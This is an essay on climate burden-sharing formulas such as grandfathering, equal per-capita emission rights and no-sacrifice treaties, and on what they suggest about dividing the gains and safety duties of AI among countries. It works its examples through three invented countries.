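# Climate burden-sharing formulas as a precedent for dividing the benefits and risks of AI

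## Two division problems: the right to emit and the gains from AI

A burden-sharing formula is a rule that computes each country's share of a total from data such as population, income or past emissions. Governments have argued over such formulas since they negotiated the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on limiting greenhouse gases. Some formulas divide the right to emit, and others divide the cost of emitting less. Artificial intelligence poses a related problem, but states have far less experience with it. A few firms and countries stand to collect much of the gain from AI, while some of its dangers cross borders. The climate talks offer more than thirty years of evidence on how states behave when someone proposes to divide something valuable by formula. That evidence can inform whether governments could agree on rules for dividing the wealth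 from AI and the duties that go with its dangers.

That evidence is relevant to AI to the extent that the two problems are alike. Both have many claimants and no authority above them. But total emissions have to shrink, whereas most people expect the total gains from AI to grow.

### A shrinking total and nobody to divide it

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so any limit on warming implies a limit on what humanity can still emit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remainder at 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. Projected emissions for 2026 are 43.3 billion tonnes, so the remainder would last less than four years at the current rate.

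An allowance is the quantity of emissions that a rule permits a country in a given period. If total emissions are fixed, a larger allowance for one country leaves less for the others. The 2015 Paris Agreement sets no allowances and lets each country write its own pledge. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest yearly assessment, reports that warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. To keep the excess as small as possible, governments would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% by 2035, but their current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by only 11–15%.

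A fairly small group could close most of that gap. The members of the G20, excluding the African Union, produce 77% of global emissions, according to UNEP (2025). But the ranking of the big emitters depends on the measure, so the choice of data favours some countries over others. Mongabay India's *India recorded world's largest absolute rise in emissions, finds UNEP* (2025) lists China, the United States and India as the three largest emitters today. The United States has released the most carbon dioxide historically, followed by China and the European Union. India's emissions per person are below the world average.

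The parties to the convention meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), which takes nearly all its substantive decisions by consensus. Depledge (2024) recounts in *Guest post* that the draft rules of procedure for the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, contained a routine UN provision, rule 42, that let a two-thirds majority decide once all efforts at consensus had failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters objected, with advice from lobbyists linked to fossil fuel interests. Donor countries wanted consensus on anything to do with money, while developing countries wanted votes. Because adopting the rules itself required consensus, the parties could not settle the dispute by voting. They still apply the draft rules, with rule 42 listed as the only exception in the UNFCCC (2017) secretariat's guide for presiding officers.

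The parties also haven't settled what consensus means. Chairs usually take it to mean that no one has stated an objection. In 2009, opposition from six countries kept the COP from formally adopting the Copenhagen Accord. A year later, the president of the Cancún conference overruled Bolivia on the ground that a single delegation has no veto, and in 2012 the president in Doha ignored Russia's clear request to speak. The number of objectors needed to block a decision therefore depends partly on who is presiding. Three quarters of the parties can vote to amend the treaty, but, as Depledge notes, governments would then have to ratify the amendment individually, so a majority still couldn't bind a state that refuses.

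The most recent conference, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, ended without a cover decision, the text that sums up a conference's political result. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of parties blocked language on fossil fuels, and a larger group then refused a draft that left the subject out. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. In both accounts, a minority and a majority could each block the text, and each preferred no text to the other's version. The parties also failed to agree on the agenda item about how they make decisions, which now passes to the next session.

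Courts have not supplied a formula. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice rejected the view that a country may pledge whatever it likes. It held that how demanding a pledge must be depends on the country's past emissions and level of development, among other things. It added that states must co-operate to achieve concrete targets or "a methodology for determining contributions of individual States". That comes close to telling governments to find a formula, but the judges named none and did not quantify any country's duty. The opinion is also neither legally binding nor judicially enforceable, as Gamboa, Munda and colleagues (2025) point out. Governments show little wish to set the numbers themselves. Bansard (2025), who leads the team of a reporting service on UN environmental talks, describes strong opposition from all types of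 countries that provide climate finance to setting burden-sharing arrangements at the multilateral level.

A state that dislikes its share can also leave. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) records that Washington gave notice of its withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, effective a year later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal describes the United States as the first and only country to announce that it is leaving. A country outside the treaty still benefits from whatever cooling the others pay for, so it loses little by leaving.

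### What there is to share in AI

AI has no counterpart to the carbon budget, because nobody knows the size of the total. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, cite economists who expect a modest lift to growth and others who think a far larger one possible within a decade. There is less doubt about where the gains would land first. A few high-income countries and China do most of the development, and in January 2025 the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models sat mainly in the United States and China. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" for efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They distinguish three things that could be shared:

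- **Development resources**, the inputs for building AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model.
- **Access to systems**, meaning the use of finished models. People can get it through an ordinary application, through an interface that lets their own software call on the model, or by downloading an open-source model.
- **Money**, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them. It could reach other countries as cash, as equity in the companies or through a global development fund.

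Climate-style formulas suit some AI benefits better than others. Money and scarce chips can be divided much like tonnes of carbon, because what one country receives is no longer available to the rest. But a downloadable model can be copied for one country without taking anything away from another. The objection to sharing a model is that it may spread dangerous capabilities.

Dennis and colleagues also expect that managing the risks of advanced AI will require international standards, both to prevent the development of dangerous systems and to keep powerful ones away from people who would use them to cause harm. Such standards create duties, and someone has to bear the burden. They also give countries without leading AI companies something to bargain with, because the leading states want their co-operation. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety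 rules. Climate negotiators have no close equivalent, because a government cannot withhold a cooler atmosphere, as it can a computer chip, from a country that did nothing to bring it about. Protection from AI accidents and misuse may well be similar to a cooler atmosphere, since a country that skimps on safety would share in the protection that others provide.

This raises the hope of a settlement in which every country gains. Eric Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* takes this hope furthest, arguing that a vast enough expansion of resources makes the exact split matter less.

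### Three invented countries

It is hard to see what a formula does when it is applied to real countries, with all their data and history. An invented world of three countries makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and the same figures can be used for every formula. Alta is small and rich, and industrialised early. Boran has a middle income and the largest emissions today. Cira is poor and populous and emits little.

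| | Alta | Boran | Cira | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 100 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Emissions (million tonnes a year) | 1,500 | 2,800 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Emissions per person (tonnes) | 15 | 7 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Income per person | $60,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| National income (trillions) | $6 | $6 | $3 | $15 |
| Share of past emissions | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |

The world's emissions must fall by half, from 5,000 to 2,500, which is slightly more than the 45% cut in the UN assessment. Boran must make some of the cuts because it alone emits 2,800, more than the target for the whole world. Its government can respond that Alta emits twice as much per person and caused twice as much of the past pollution. Alta and Boran have the same national income, but Boran has four times as many people. Their "ability to pay" is therefore equal when measured by national income,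 but Boran's is much lower when measured by income per person.

Alta has the largest share of past emissions, like the United States. Boran has the largest share of present emissions, like China, and Cira emits less per person than the world average, like India. The resemblance mostly ends there. India, for example, is the world's third-largest emitter, while Cira emits the least of the three.

### Who gives and who receives

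A baseline is the starting position from which people measure shares, cuts or gains. Suppose the three governments are considering a plan that allows Alta 500, Boran 1,200 and Cira 800. These allowances add up to the required 2,500 and follow no particular formula.

The first baseline is present emissions. Compared with that, Alta gives up 1,000 and Boran 1,600, while Cira may emit 100 more. By this measure, only Cira gains, and the other two bear the burden of its growth.

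If the atmosphere instead belongs to everyone equally, the 2,500 million tonnes, spread over a billion people, come to 2.5 tonnes each. That would entitle Alta to 250 million tonnes, Boran to 1,000 million and Cira to 1,250 million. The plan therefore gives Alta 250 million more than its entitlement and Boran 200 million more, and all 450 million come from Cira, the poorest of the three. The allowances are the same as before, and only the assumption about who owned what before the talks began has changed. A government that gets its preferred assumption accepted has won most of the argument about shares.

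Negotiators also have a more practical baseline, the no-agreement outcome, which is what each party would have if the talks failed. For the three countries, this might mean emissions that stay at 5,000 and the resulting climate damage. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off than at the baseline and none worse off. Where every party can refuse or walk away, a deal that is not a Pareto improvement over the no-agreement outcome is unlikely to last, because at least one government would do better without it.

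Counted in tonnes alone, no division of 2,500 can be a Pareto improvement on a division of 5,000, since at least one country must end up with less than it has. An agreement passes only if, in every country, the damage avoided or the money received outweighs the cost of the cuts. Each government makes that estimate itself, so one that expects mild damage, or claims to, can demand a lot in return for signing.

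The baseline matters in the same way for AI, although the sums look more generous. Suppose firms in Alta make $100 billion a year in profit from selling AI around the world, and Alta offers Cira $10 billion of it. The offer is a gift if the profits belong to the firms and Alta has the right to tax them. But if every person has an equal claim to the profits, Cira, which has half the world's people, is owed $50 billion, and the offer is $40 billion short.

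If the baseline is no agreement, the value of the offer depends on how AI would affect Cira without one. Cira might get some of the benefit anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But AI might also undercut the wages on which Cira's export industries depend, leaving Cira worse off without an agreement than it is today. Suppose that loss came to $30 billion a year. Cira would be better off accepting the $10 billion than refusing it, and Alta might think the money well spent if Cira adopted Alta's safety rules in return. The deal would then be a Pareto improvement on no agreement, but Cira would still be $20 billion a year poorer than it is today.

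## Grandfathering: shares in proportion to past emissions

Grandfathering gives larger future shares to those who already emit more. As a formula it reads:

allowance = cap × (the country's emissions in the base year ÷ the world's emissions in the base year)

The cap is the total the world may emit, and the base year is the year negotiators pick to set the shares. If the base year is the present year, Alta's share is 30%, Boran's is 56% and Cira's is 14%. Under a cap of 2,500 million tonnes, they may emit 750, 1,400 and 350 million tonnes respectively.

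Grandfathering is equivalent to an equal percentage cut for every country, in this case half. This can look like equal treatment, but it leaves the gap in emissions per person at more than ten to one, with the average Altan still allowed 7.5 tonnes a year and the average Ciran only 0.7. Cira has to cut its emissions even though its people already emit less than the 2.5 tonnes per person that the cap would allow on average.

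Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, trace the word "grandfathering" to voting laws in the United States after the Civil War. "Grandfather clauses" excused men from new voting tests if their forebears had been able to vote, which in practice meant white men. Dooley and colleagues see a parallel with dividing emissions this way, since both treat an unjust division of rights as the reason for continuing it.

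In *What is grandfathering?*, the philosopher Carl Knight (2012) distinguishes a strong version of grandfathering, in which shares depend only on past emissions, from a moderate version, in which past emissions are one reason among several and can be outweighed by the others. He finds the strong version indefensible and thinks climate policy has mostly followed the moderate one.

### How the base year decides the shares

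Suppose that twenty years ago Alta emitted as much as it does today, while Boran and Cira were only starting to industrialise. Using that year as the base gives Alta a much larger share.

| Million tonnes a year | Alta | Boran | Cira | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions twenty years ago | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Allowance, with that year as base | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Allowance, with the present year as base | 750 | 1,400 | 350 | 2,500 |

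With the earlier base year, Alta has to cut its present emissions by 17%, and the other two countries have to cut theirs by 64%. An early base year favours countries that industrialised first, and a late one favours countries whose emissions grew later. A future base year would be worse, because every government could raise its share by emitting more until then.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, used 1990 as the base year. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), an article-by-article history of the talks, finds that no one seriously challenged that choice. It came from the 1992 convention, under which industrialised countries were already supposed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Canada wanted an average over several years, and for a while the negotiators considered 1988–92, but they dropped the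 idea partly because the data from before 1990 were incomplete. Japan tried to introduce 1995, but the chairman of the talks, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina, was reluctant to consider it because he feared a new dispute over one of the few points on which the parties had agreed early.

Japan did get a 1995 baseline for part of its emissions. The protocol covers six gases, and emissions of three of them, all industrial gases used in small amounts, had risen in many countries since 1990. The United States proposed a 1995 baseline for these three, mainly to meet Japanese concerns. Norway objected that this would penalize it for having already cut its emissions of them between 1990 and 1995. The negotiators let each country choose either year as its baseline for the three gases.

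In the final session, at Australia's request, the chairman read out a sentence on counting emissions from land-use change in the 1990 baseline, and the parties adopted it without objection. Australia had been clearing a lot of forest in 1990, so the sentence raised the baseline for its target.

The effect was largest in the former communist countries, whose industry collapsed after 1990. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania had already won permission to use base years from before the collapse, while Russia and Ukraine kept 1990. Estrada's draft proposed a 5% cut for each of those two, but their final targets required no cut. Their emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level, so they held more allowances than they needed.

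Under such a target, a country whose emissions fell from 100 units in 1990 to 65 receives 100 allowances and has 35 to spare, without having adopted any climate policy. Even the 5% cut in the draft would have left it with 30. The protocol also let countries sell allowances or save them for later periods, so another country could buy the 35 and emit that much more. Critics called these surpluses "hot air". A 1995 base year would have removed much of the surplus, because much of the collapse had happened by then.

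Knight's more basic objection to base years is that the cutoff is morally arbitrary. With a one-year base, a country's emissions from 364 days ago count fully and those from 366 days ago don't count at all. A cold country that had a mild winter in the base year would receive too small a share for every normal winter afterwards. Knight would rather use people's average emissions per year of life, which avoids relying on a single year, but no government keeps such figures.

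### Free allowances in the EU carbon market

The European Union applied grandfathering to companies. Since 2005 its carbon market has required power stations and large factories to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Knight notes that governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances in the first phase (2005–2007) and at least 90% in the second (2008–2012). They based the amounts largely on each plant's past emissions.

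A free allowance is still worth money. If allowances trade at €20, a power company that burns enough coal to emit a tonne uses up an allowance it could have sold for €20. It therefore counts the €20 as a cost when it sets its prices, even though it got the allowance for free. In *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) estimated that power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the allowance price, so customers would be charged €12 to €20 for a €20 allowance.

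The EU then changed the rule. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their allowances, mainly at auction, so the money goes to governments. Many manufacturers still receive free allowances, but the amount depends on how much the cleanest tenth of plants in their industry emit per unit of output, so a factory no longer gets more allowances for being dirtier.

Grandfathered allowances would be a gift of money to countries, too, if governments could trade them. At $20 a tonne, Alta's 750 million allowances would be worth $15 billion a year, or $150 per Altan, while Cira's would be worth $7 billion a year, or $14 per Ciran.

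### The argument from first use

In *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, Kamminga (2020) describes grandfathering as arguably the principle that politicians practise most and philosophers oppose most. In 2009 the political theorist Simon Caney wrote that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it. Bovens (2011) responded with *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*.

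John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person who fences off and works a piece of common land can come to own it, on two conditions. Enough land of the same quality must remain for others, and nobody may take more than they can put to use. Bovens carries the argument over to the atmosphere in these steps:

1. Before industrialisation, the atmosphere could absorb a certain amount of greenhouse gas without harm, and hardly anyone used this capacity.
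2. People in some countries then began to use it productively. They left enough for everyone else, so they met both of Locke's conditions.
3. At some point the spare capacity ran out. From then on, any additional use harmed others, and nobody could fairly claim more.
4. When a commons closes in this way, people normally keep some claim to what they had fairly acquired. If a lake can't support all its fishing boats, the authorities set quotas with an eye to what each fisher has invested. They don't divide the catch equally among everyone who lives nearby.
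5. Countries that built up their industry before the capacity ran out therefore have some claim to larger allowances.

An obvious objection is that the atmosphere, unlike a farmer's field, can't be fenced. Bovens replies that this affects only the form of the right, since people hold quotas where fences don't work, as in fishing.

Bovens limits the argument. He thinks it would border on "moral madness" to tell India that its people may emit a hundredth of what Americans emit because that was the ratio when the atmosphere's capacity ran out. He compares the atmosphere with a lake that has no room for more pleasure boats. Newcomers who can't get a mooring lose very little, since they can find another lake or another hobby. But a country that can't get emission permits has no such alternative and may stay poor. Locke's condition about leaving enough for others therefore still applies after the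 first acquisition, and a serious enough breach weakens the owner's right. Bovens ends by listing five things to balance, including early investment, compensation for harmful emissions and the needs of poor countries. He expects this balancing to produce emission rights that start out unequal and converge.

Past use is by then only one of five considerations, and without weights they do not yield a formula. The argument also does not support a base year like 1990. Bovens does not know when the capacity ran out (he uses 1960 as a made-up date), but he puts it before anyone understood the danger, and he holds that rich countries owe something for what they emitted afterwards. Grandfathering from 1990 would give them larger shares for much of that later pollution.

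Caney, quoted by Kamminga, objects that grandfathering ignores need, and so would lock poor countries into poverty, and that it rewards people for the behaviour that caused the problem. Bovens answers the first objection by giving weight to subsistence and development, but his answer to the second covers only early, harmless emissions. Knight finds a flaw in the underlying right to claim unowned things. That right appeals to us because everyone holds it equally, but people born after the last share has gone can't exercise it. They get what their country happens to have inherited, for which they deserve neither credit nor blame. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because nearly everyone who will live under a climate treaty was born too late to claim anything.

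Kamminga tries to defend grandfathering by basing the claim on the fuel rather than the emissions. He argues that coal was just a rock until particular societies worked out how to run an economy on it, so those societies have a special claim to its use. This would favour Western countries over ones that industrialised quickly with borrowed methods. But even if a society deserves some reward for inventing the steam engine, it is hard to see why the reward should be a larger share of allowed emissions. Kamminga himself would add duties to avoid harm and to pay according to ability.

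### The argument from the cost of changing

In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2013), Knight argues that cutting emissions to a given low level hurts people in high-emitting countries more than people who were already close to that level, because people in high-emitting countries have arranged their lives around high emissions. For example, they may need a car to get to work because there are no buses where they live. This argument does not depend on anyone having earned a right to emit.

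If two equally rich people emit 10 and 5 tonnes a year and must together come down to 10, equal shares would take 5 tonnes from the high emitter and nothing from the low one. Knight would rather give them something like 6 and 4, so that the high emitter cuts 4 tonnes and the low emitter 1. His reason is that high emitters would have to cut much more to reach an equal share, even though he thinks each tonne is usually easier for them to give up because they have more cheap ways left to cut emissions.

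His real example is Australia and Germany, whose people were about equally well off in 2009, though Australians emitted 18.2 tonnes each and Germans 9. A limit of 6 tonnes for both would mean a cut of 67% for Australians and 33% for Germans. Limits of 8 tonnes for Australians and 4 for Germans would mean cuts of 56% and 44%.

The argument works best between equally rich countries. Knight accepts that poor countries should receive whatever allowances they need for development, and that this outweighs nearly any claim rich countries make based on past emissions. In the invented world, his argument would give Alta a slightly larger allowance than an equally rich country that had emitted less, but there is no such country. It does not support giving Altans ten times as much as Cirans.

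The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that people cannot claim compensation for losing an advantage they should have known was illegitimate. Men, for example, have no claim against women when an employer stops favouring men. Knight replies that some men may still lose more than others, and that the men who lose less could compensate them. High emitters would likewise receive their extra allowances at the expense of other rich people. Knight adds that ordinary people in high-emitting societies, unlike slave owners, were not confronted every day with the harm they were doing. This excuse weakens over time, and is much weaker for someone who bought a house far from any railway station in 2020 than for someone who did so in 1985.

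In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Schuessler (2017) argues that people in industrialised countries learned around 1990, through no fault of their own, that they would have to change their way of life drastically. In his view, people who suffer such a shock deserve time to adapt, even if they are fairly well off, but they don't deserve compensation. Rich countries could therefore cut their emissions step by step from a reference year such as 1990. Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha made a related argument in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice* (2011). They held, with major qualifications, that people who had planned their lives around high emissions could permissibly expect to continue for a while.

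A temporary rule is easier to defend than a permanent one, but it has two weaknesses. If the shock came in 1990, people have now had more than 35 years to adapt. A temporary rule can also allocate a large part of a shrinking total. Suppose that the world's emissions fall linearly to zero over thirty years, and that the allocation shifts linearly from past shares to some fairer principle over the first fifteen. Past shares have no weight in the second half of the period, but they still determine the division of about 42% of all remaining emissions, because most of the emissions come early.

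### A treaty that leaves no state worse off

Some writers accept that grandfathering is unfair but still recommend something like it. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty must leave every state better off in its own judgment, because states do not sign treaties that harm them. They want to keep the redistribution of wealth out of the treaty because, if rich countries owe poor ones help, there are better ways to give it than through emission limits.

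The three countries show what such a treaty might involve. Suppose that each of them halves its emissions, with these results:

| Billion dollars a year | Alta | Boran | Cira | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cuts | 60 | 120 | 20 | 200 |
| Climate damage avoided | 50 | 90 | 260 | 400 |
| Net gain | −10 | −30 | 240 | 200 |

The treaty would gain the world $200 billion a year, but Alta and Boran would lose from it and refuse to sign. If Cira pays Alta $10 billion and Boran $30 billion, those two break even and Cira is still $200 billion ahead. If Cira pays slightly more, all three have a reason to sign. The treaty is then a Pareto improvement on no agreement, and the poorest country is paying the two largest emitters to stop harming it.

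The philosopher John Broome, in *Climate Matters* (2012), proposes that future generations pay for emissions cuts instead. Emissions are wasteful in the economist's sense because emitters don't bear the damage they cause, and some emissions do more harm than good. Stopping those emissions produces a gain large enough to compensate everyone who gives something up. People alive today could cut emissions and, in return, invest less in roads, buildings and machines for their descendants, who would inherit less of those things but a better climate, and be better off overall. No generation would have to make a sacrifice. Broome does not think this is just, because emitters are harming others and ought to bear the cost of stopping. But he considers a treaty without sacrifice much better than none, and appeals for sacrifice had achieved little.

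The usual objection is that such a treaty pays polluters. Knight compares this to protection money, which a shopkeeper may be right to pay, but that does not make the demand legitimate. Broome could agree, since he recommends the payment without calling it fair. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat the result as a fair starting point for the next agreement.

The baseline is also more generous to emitters than ordinary grandfathering, under which Alta has to bear the cost of halving its emissions. Under a no-sacrifice treaty, Alta can demand payment for any part of that cost that exceeds its own benefit, as though it owned all the emissions it was planning to make. If the baseline were instead that nobody may damage Cira's climate, Alta and Boran would have to pay for their own cuts. A baseline of planned emissions also encourages governments to exaggerate, because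 a government that forecasts rapid growth in its emissions, or very expensive cuts, can ask for more. Knight notes that governments have an incentive to overstate what cuts cost them.

The case for such a treaty depends on states being willing to accept it, and the record is discouraging. During the 2009 Copenhagen conference, someone leaked a draft that Denmark had prepared with other developed countries. As Bovens recounts, it called for halving global emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, with an 80% cut for developed countries. Developing countries calculated that people in rich countries could still emit about twice as much as people in poor ones. They were furious, although the agreement might well have left many of them better off than no agreement, because of the damage it would have avoided. The draft also placed new limits on emerging economies, so unequal shares were not the only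 grievance. But governments seem to compare an offer with what they think they are owed, as well as with what they would get if the talks failed.

### Grandfathering inside fair-share studies

The Paris Agreement left each country to write its own pledge, so researchers have tried to calculate what a fair pledge would be. An influential study by Robiou du Pont and colleagues, published in *Nature Climate Change* in December 2016, compared the pledges with several ideas of fairness. It rated the European Union's pledge as more equitable than China's or India's, a result that EcoEquity's *Cascading biases against poorer countries* (2018) calls counter-intuitive.

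Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries in Robiou du Pont*, traced the result to grandfathering. One of the five approaches to fairness in Robiou du Pont's study, labelled "constant emission ratio", was grandfathering, included because many developed countries implicitly follow it. Kartha and colleagues object that this describes a political position and gives no reason to think it fair. The approach allotted each person in the European Union four times the emissions of each person in India, and each American nine times as much as each person in India.

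Despite their names, two more of the five approaches, "equal per capita" and "capability", also began from present shares and moved only gradually to the stated principle. Because global emissions were falling fast, nearly half of the remaining carbon budget was allocated according to past emissions, much as in the thirty-year example. Kartha and colleagues also reject the practical excuse for the delay, because the study divided tradable allowances and a country that could not cut quickly could have bought extra ones. The study also left out the only category in its source that rested solely on responsibility for past emissions, which would have moved the results in the opposite direction.

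The problem went beyond one study. Dooley and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with Kartha's, reviewed sixteen attempts to calculate fair shares and found that ten were presented as neutral. Some treated grandfathering as one end of a range of fair options and then took a point in the middle, a choice that readers can't see from the final score alone. Dooley and colleagues argue that there is no meaningful middle between guaranteeing poor people a decent minimum and guaranteeing rich people their existing advantage.

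The critics, including Caney, have commitments of their own, and they go too far in treating grandfathering as morally indefensible, given the arguments of Bovens and Knight. But neither Bovens nor Knight would support what these studies did. Knight's argument is strong only when applied among rich countries, and the studies applied grandfathering to the whole world. Dooley and colleagues also found that more recent studies tended to be more open about their moral assumptions. A later paper in *Nature Communications*, *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, drops the gradual start. It concludes that existing assessments of national pledges reward high emitters, and that applying the Paris Agreement's equity obligations at once would require substantial financial support now.

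## Equal emission rights per person, and contraction and convergence

The main rival to grandfathering ignores what countries emit and counts their people instead. The equal per-capita rule divides a total among countries in proportion to their populations:

allowance = cap × (the country's population ÷ the world's population)

As before, a cap of 2,500 million tonnes allows 2.5 tonnes per person, which gives Alta 250 million tonnes, Boran 1,000 million and Cira 1,250 million. Alta has to cut its present emissions by 83% and Boran by 64%, while Cira's allowance exceeds its present emissions by 550 million tonnes.

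### Dividing what nature absorbs

Agarwal and Narain (1991), of the Centre for Science and Environment, an environmental group in New Delhi, made an influential early case for the rule. *Global Warming in an Unequal World* accused the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, of "environmental colonialism" for ranking India as the world's fifth-largest contributor of greenhouse gases. They doubted some of the institute's emission figures but objected mainly to an inconspicuous step in its arithmetic.

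Oceans, plants and soils absorb much of the carbon dioxide people emit. By the institute's figures, people released 31,100 million tonnes a year, and only 13,600 million stayed in the air. The institute held each country responsible for a share of the remaining gas equal to its share of emissions. In effect, this grandfathered the absorption by crediting it to countries in proportion to their emissions. The United States got credit for 2,519 million tonnes and India for 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people.

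Agarwal and Narain kept the emission figures and redid the rest:

1. They divided the natural absorption of carbon dioxide and methane among countries by population. This gave each country its permissible emissions.
2. They subtracted these from what the country actually emitted.
3. Countries such as India and China had emitted less than their share. They handed the unused part to the countries that had emitted too much, again according to population.
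4. They counted whatever remained as the country's contribution to warming, and added all of its CFCs, industrial gases for which there is no natural sink.

| Contribution to the build-up of gases (million tonnes of carbon equivalent a year) | Absorption divided by emissions | Absorption divided by population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 | 1,532 |
| Brazil | 610 | 1,017 |
| China | 380 | 35 |
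| India | 230 | 0.7 |
| Japan | 220 | 140 |

The industrialised countries' share of the blame rose from 53% to 67%, though nobody's emissions had changed.

The new method did not favour every poor country. Brazil's contribution rose because of the burning of the Amazon forest, and Laos, also losing forest, ranked second in the world per person, behind Qatar. The results again depended on the choice of year. The institute had used Brazil's forest loss in 1987, when landowners were rushing to clear land before a tax credit ran out. Using the average for 1978–88 instead cut Brazil's estimated carbon dioxide emissions by about two-thirds and raised the industrialised countries' share of the blame to nearly 80%. India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* concludes that scientists in poor countries can't take part in such disputes unless they can get the data and methods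 that their colleagues in rich countries use.

Agarwal and Narain wanted to turn the calculation into a market. Countries would receive quotas in proportion to their population, adding up to what nature absorbs, and could sell what they did not use. They estimated that India would earn $8.3 billion a year, about half of what it was investing in electricity. The United States would pay $6.3 billion for other countries' quotas and another $38.3 billion in fines, at $25 a tonne, for emissions beyond what nature could absorb. The income from unused quotas would give India a reason to keep its emissions low.

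The case for equal emission rights rests on the moral premise that nobody made or owns the atmosphere, so nobody can claim more of it than anyone else without giving a reason. Supporters seldom argue for this at length, and McLaughlin (2024) notes in *Global egalitarianism and climate change* that many have found equal shares self-evident.

John Locke's theory of property, which Bovens used to defend early emitters, only partly supports the premise. Hickey (2023), in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and “Pre-Institutional” Limits on Resource Appropriation*, starts from another part of the theory, everyone's equal right to the means of staying alive. People may take unequal amounts of a resource while it is plentiful, but once it runs short, nobody may keep a surplus that others need to survive. This protects a Ciran's cooking fire against an Altan's second car, but it doesn't require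 that both of them get 2.5 tonnes.

### Births, needs and governments

The per-capita rule gives a country more allowances as its population grows, but this rewards population growth only slightly. At $20 a tonne, an extra Ciran would bring the country at most $50 a year, less than 1% of the average income there, and few governments would encourage births for that.

The effect on other countries is more serious. If Cira grows from 500 million people to 700 million while the other two stay the same size, the equal share drops from 2.5 tonnes per person to about 2.1. Cira gains 208 million tonnes a year from the other two. Boran loses 167 million and Alta loses 42 million, though neither caused the change.

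The usual reply is to fix the population figures at an agreed year. Cira's allowance then stays at 1,250 million tonnes however much its population grows. But the average Ciran gets 1.8 tonnes and the average Altan 2.5, so the shares are no longer equal, and children born after the cutoff add nothing to their country's allowance. Countries also have to bargain over which population year to use, much as they do over the base year in grandfathering.

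People also need different amounts of energy. Someone with hard winters has to burn more fuel to be as comfortable as someone in a mild climate. Agarwal and Narain contrasted the "survival emissions" of the poor with the "luxury emissions" of the rich, and asked whether anyone could fairly equate the methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field with the exhaust of a large car. Yet their formula gives both the same weight. The philosopher Henry Shue draws the same distinction and, as Hickey reports, concludes only that countries should divide emissions "somewhat more equally" than they do now.

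A formula can allow for needs by setting aside enough for everyone's necessities and dividing the rest equally. Suppose that necessities take 2 tonnes per person a year in cold Alta and 1 tonne elsewhere. They use up 1,100 million tonnes, and the remaining 1,400 million come to 1.4 tonnes per person. Alta then gets 340 million tonnes, Boran 960 million and Cira 1,200 million. These are fairly close to equal shares, but somebody has to decide what counts as a necessity, and every government will have a view about its own climate, distances and industries. GLOBE International, an association of parliamentarians that campaigned for equal shares, predicted in its history of the talks, *Global Equity & Climate Change*, that once negotiators let in other indicators, 180 countries would spend a century on 180 different arguments about equity. This is a good reason to want a simple rule, but it doesn't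 show that equal shares are fair.

The argument for equal shares is about people, but a treaty would give the allowances to governments. If Cira sold its spare 550 million tonnes at $20 a tonne, it would earn $11 billion a year, or $22 per Ciran, and the formula would not require the government to pass any of it on.

The national average also hides rich people in poor countries. Suppose the richest tenth of Cirans emit 5 tonnes each and the rest emit 1 tonne each. The rich tenth use twice the equal share, but Cira stays far below its limit because 450 million poor people leave most of their rights unused.

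Governments also receive the allowances under grandfathering, so this is hardly a reason to prefer it. A government could sell the allowances and pay everyone an equal dividend, as some people now propose to do with the profits from AI. But a treaty requiring this would dictate how governments spend their own revenue.

### Whether emissions need a formula of their own

Some philosophers who want a far more equal world still reject equal emission rights. Simon Caney and Chris Armstrong, whose arguments McLaughlin sets out and answers, hold that justice concerns how well people's lives go as a whole. In their view, emissions are one of many things that contribute to a good life, and people can often replace them with something else. Someone with a good income and cheap solar power may therefore have few emission rights without being treated unjustly. Caney asks why anyone who cares about people's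 total share of goods would apply a separate principle to one of those goods.

In the three-country example, equal shares would give Cira half of the world's allowances and still leave the average Altan ten times as rich as the average Ciran. Someone who cared about overall equality might instead give Cira all 2,500 million tonnes, or no allowances and a great deal of money.

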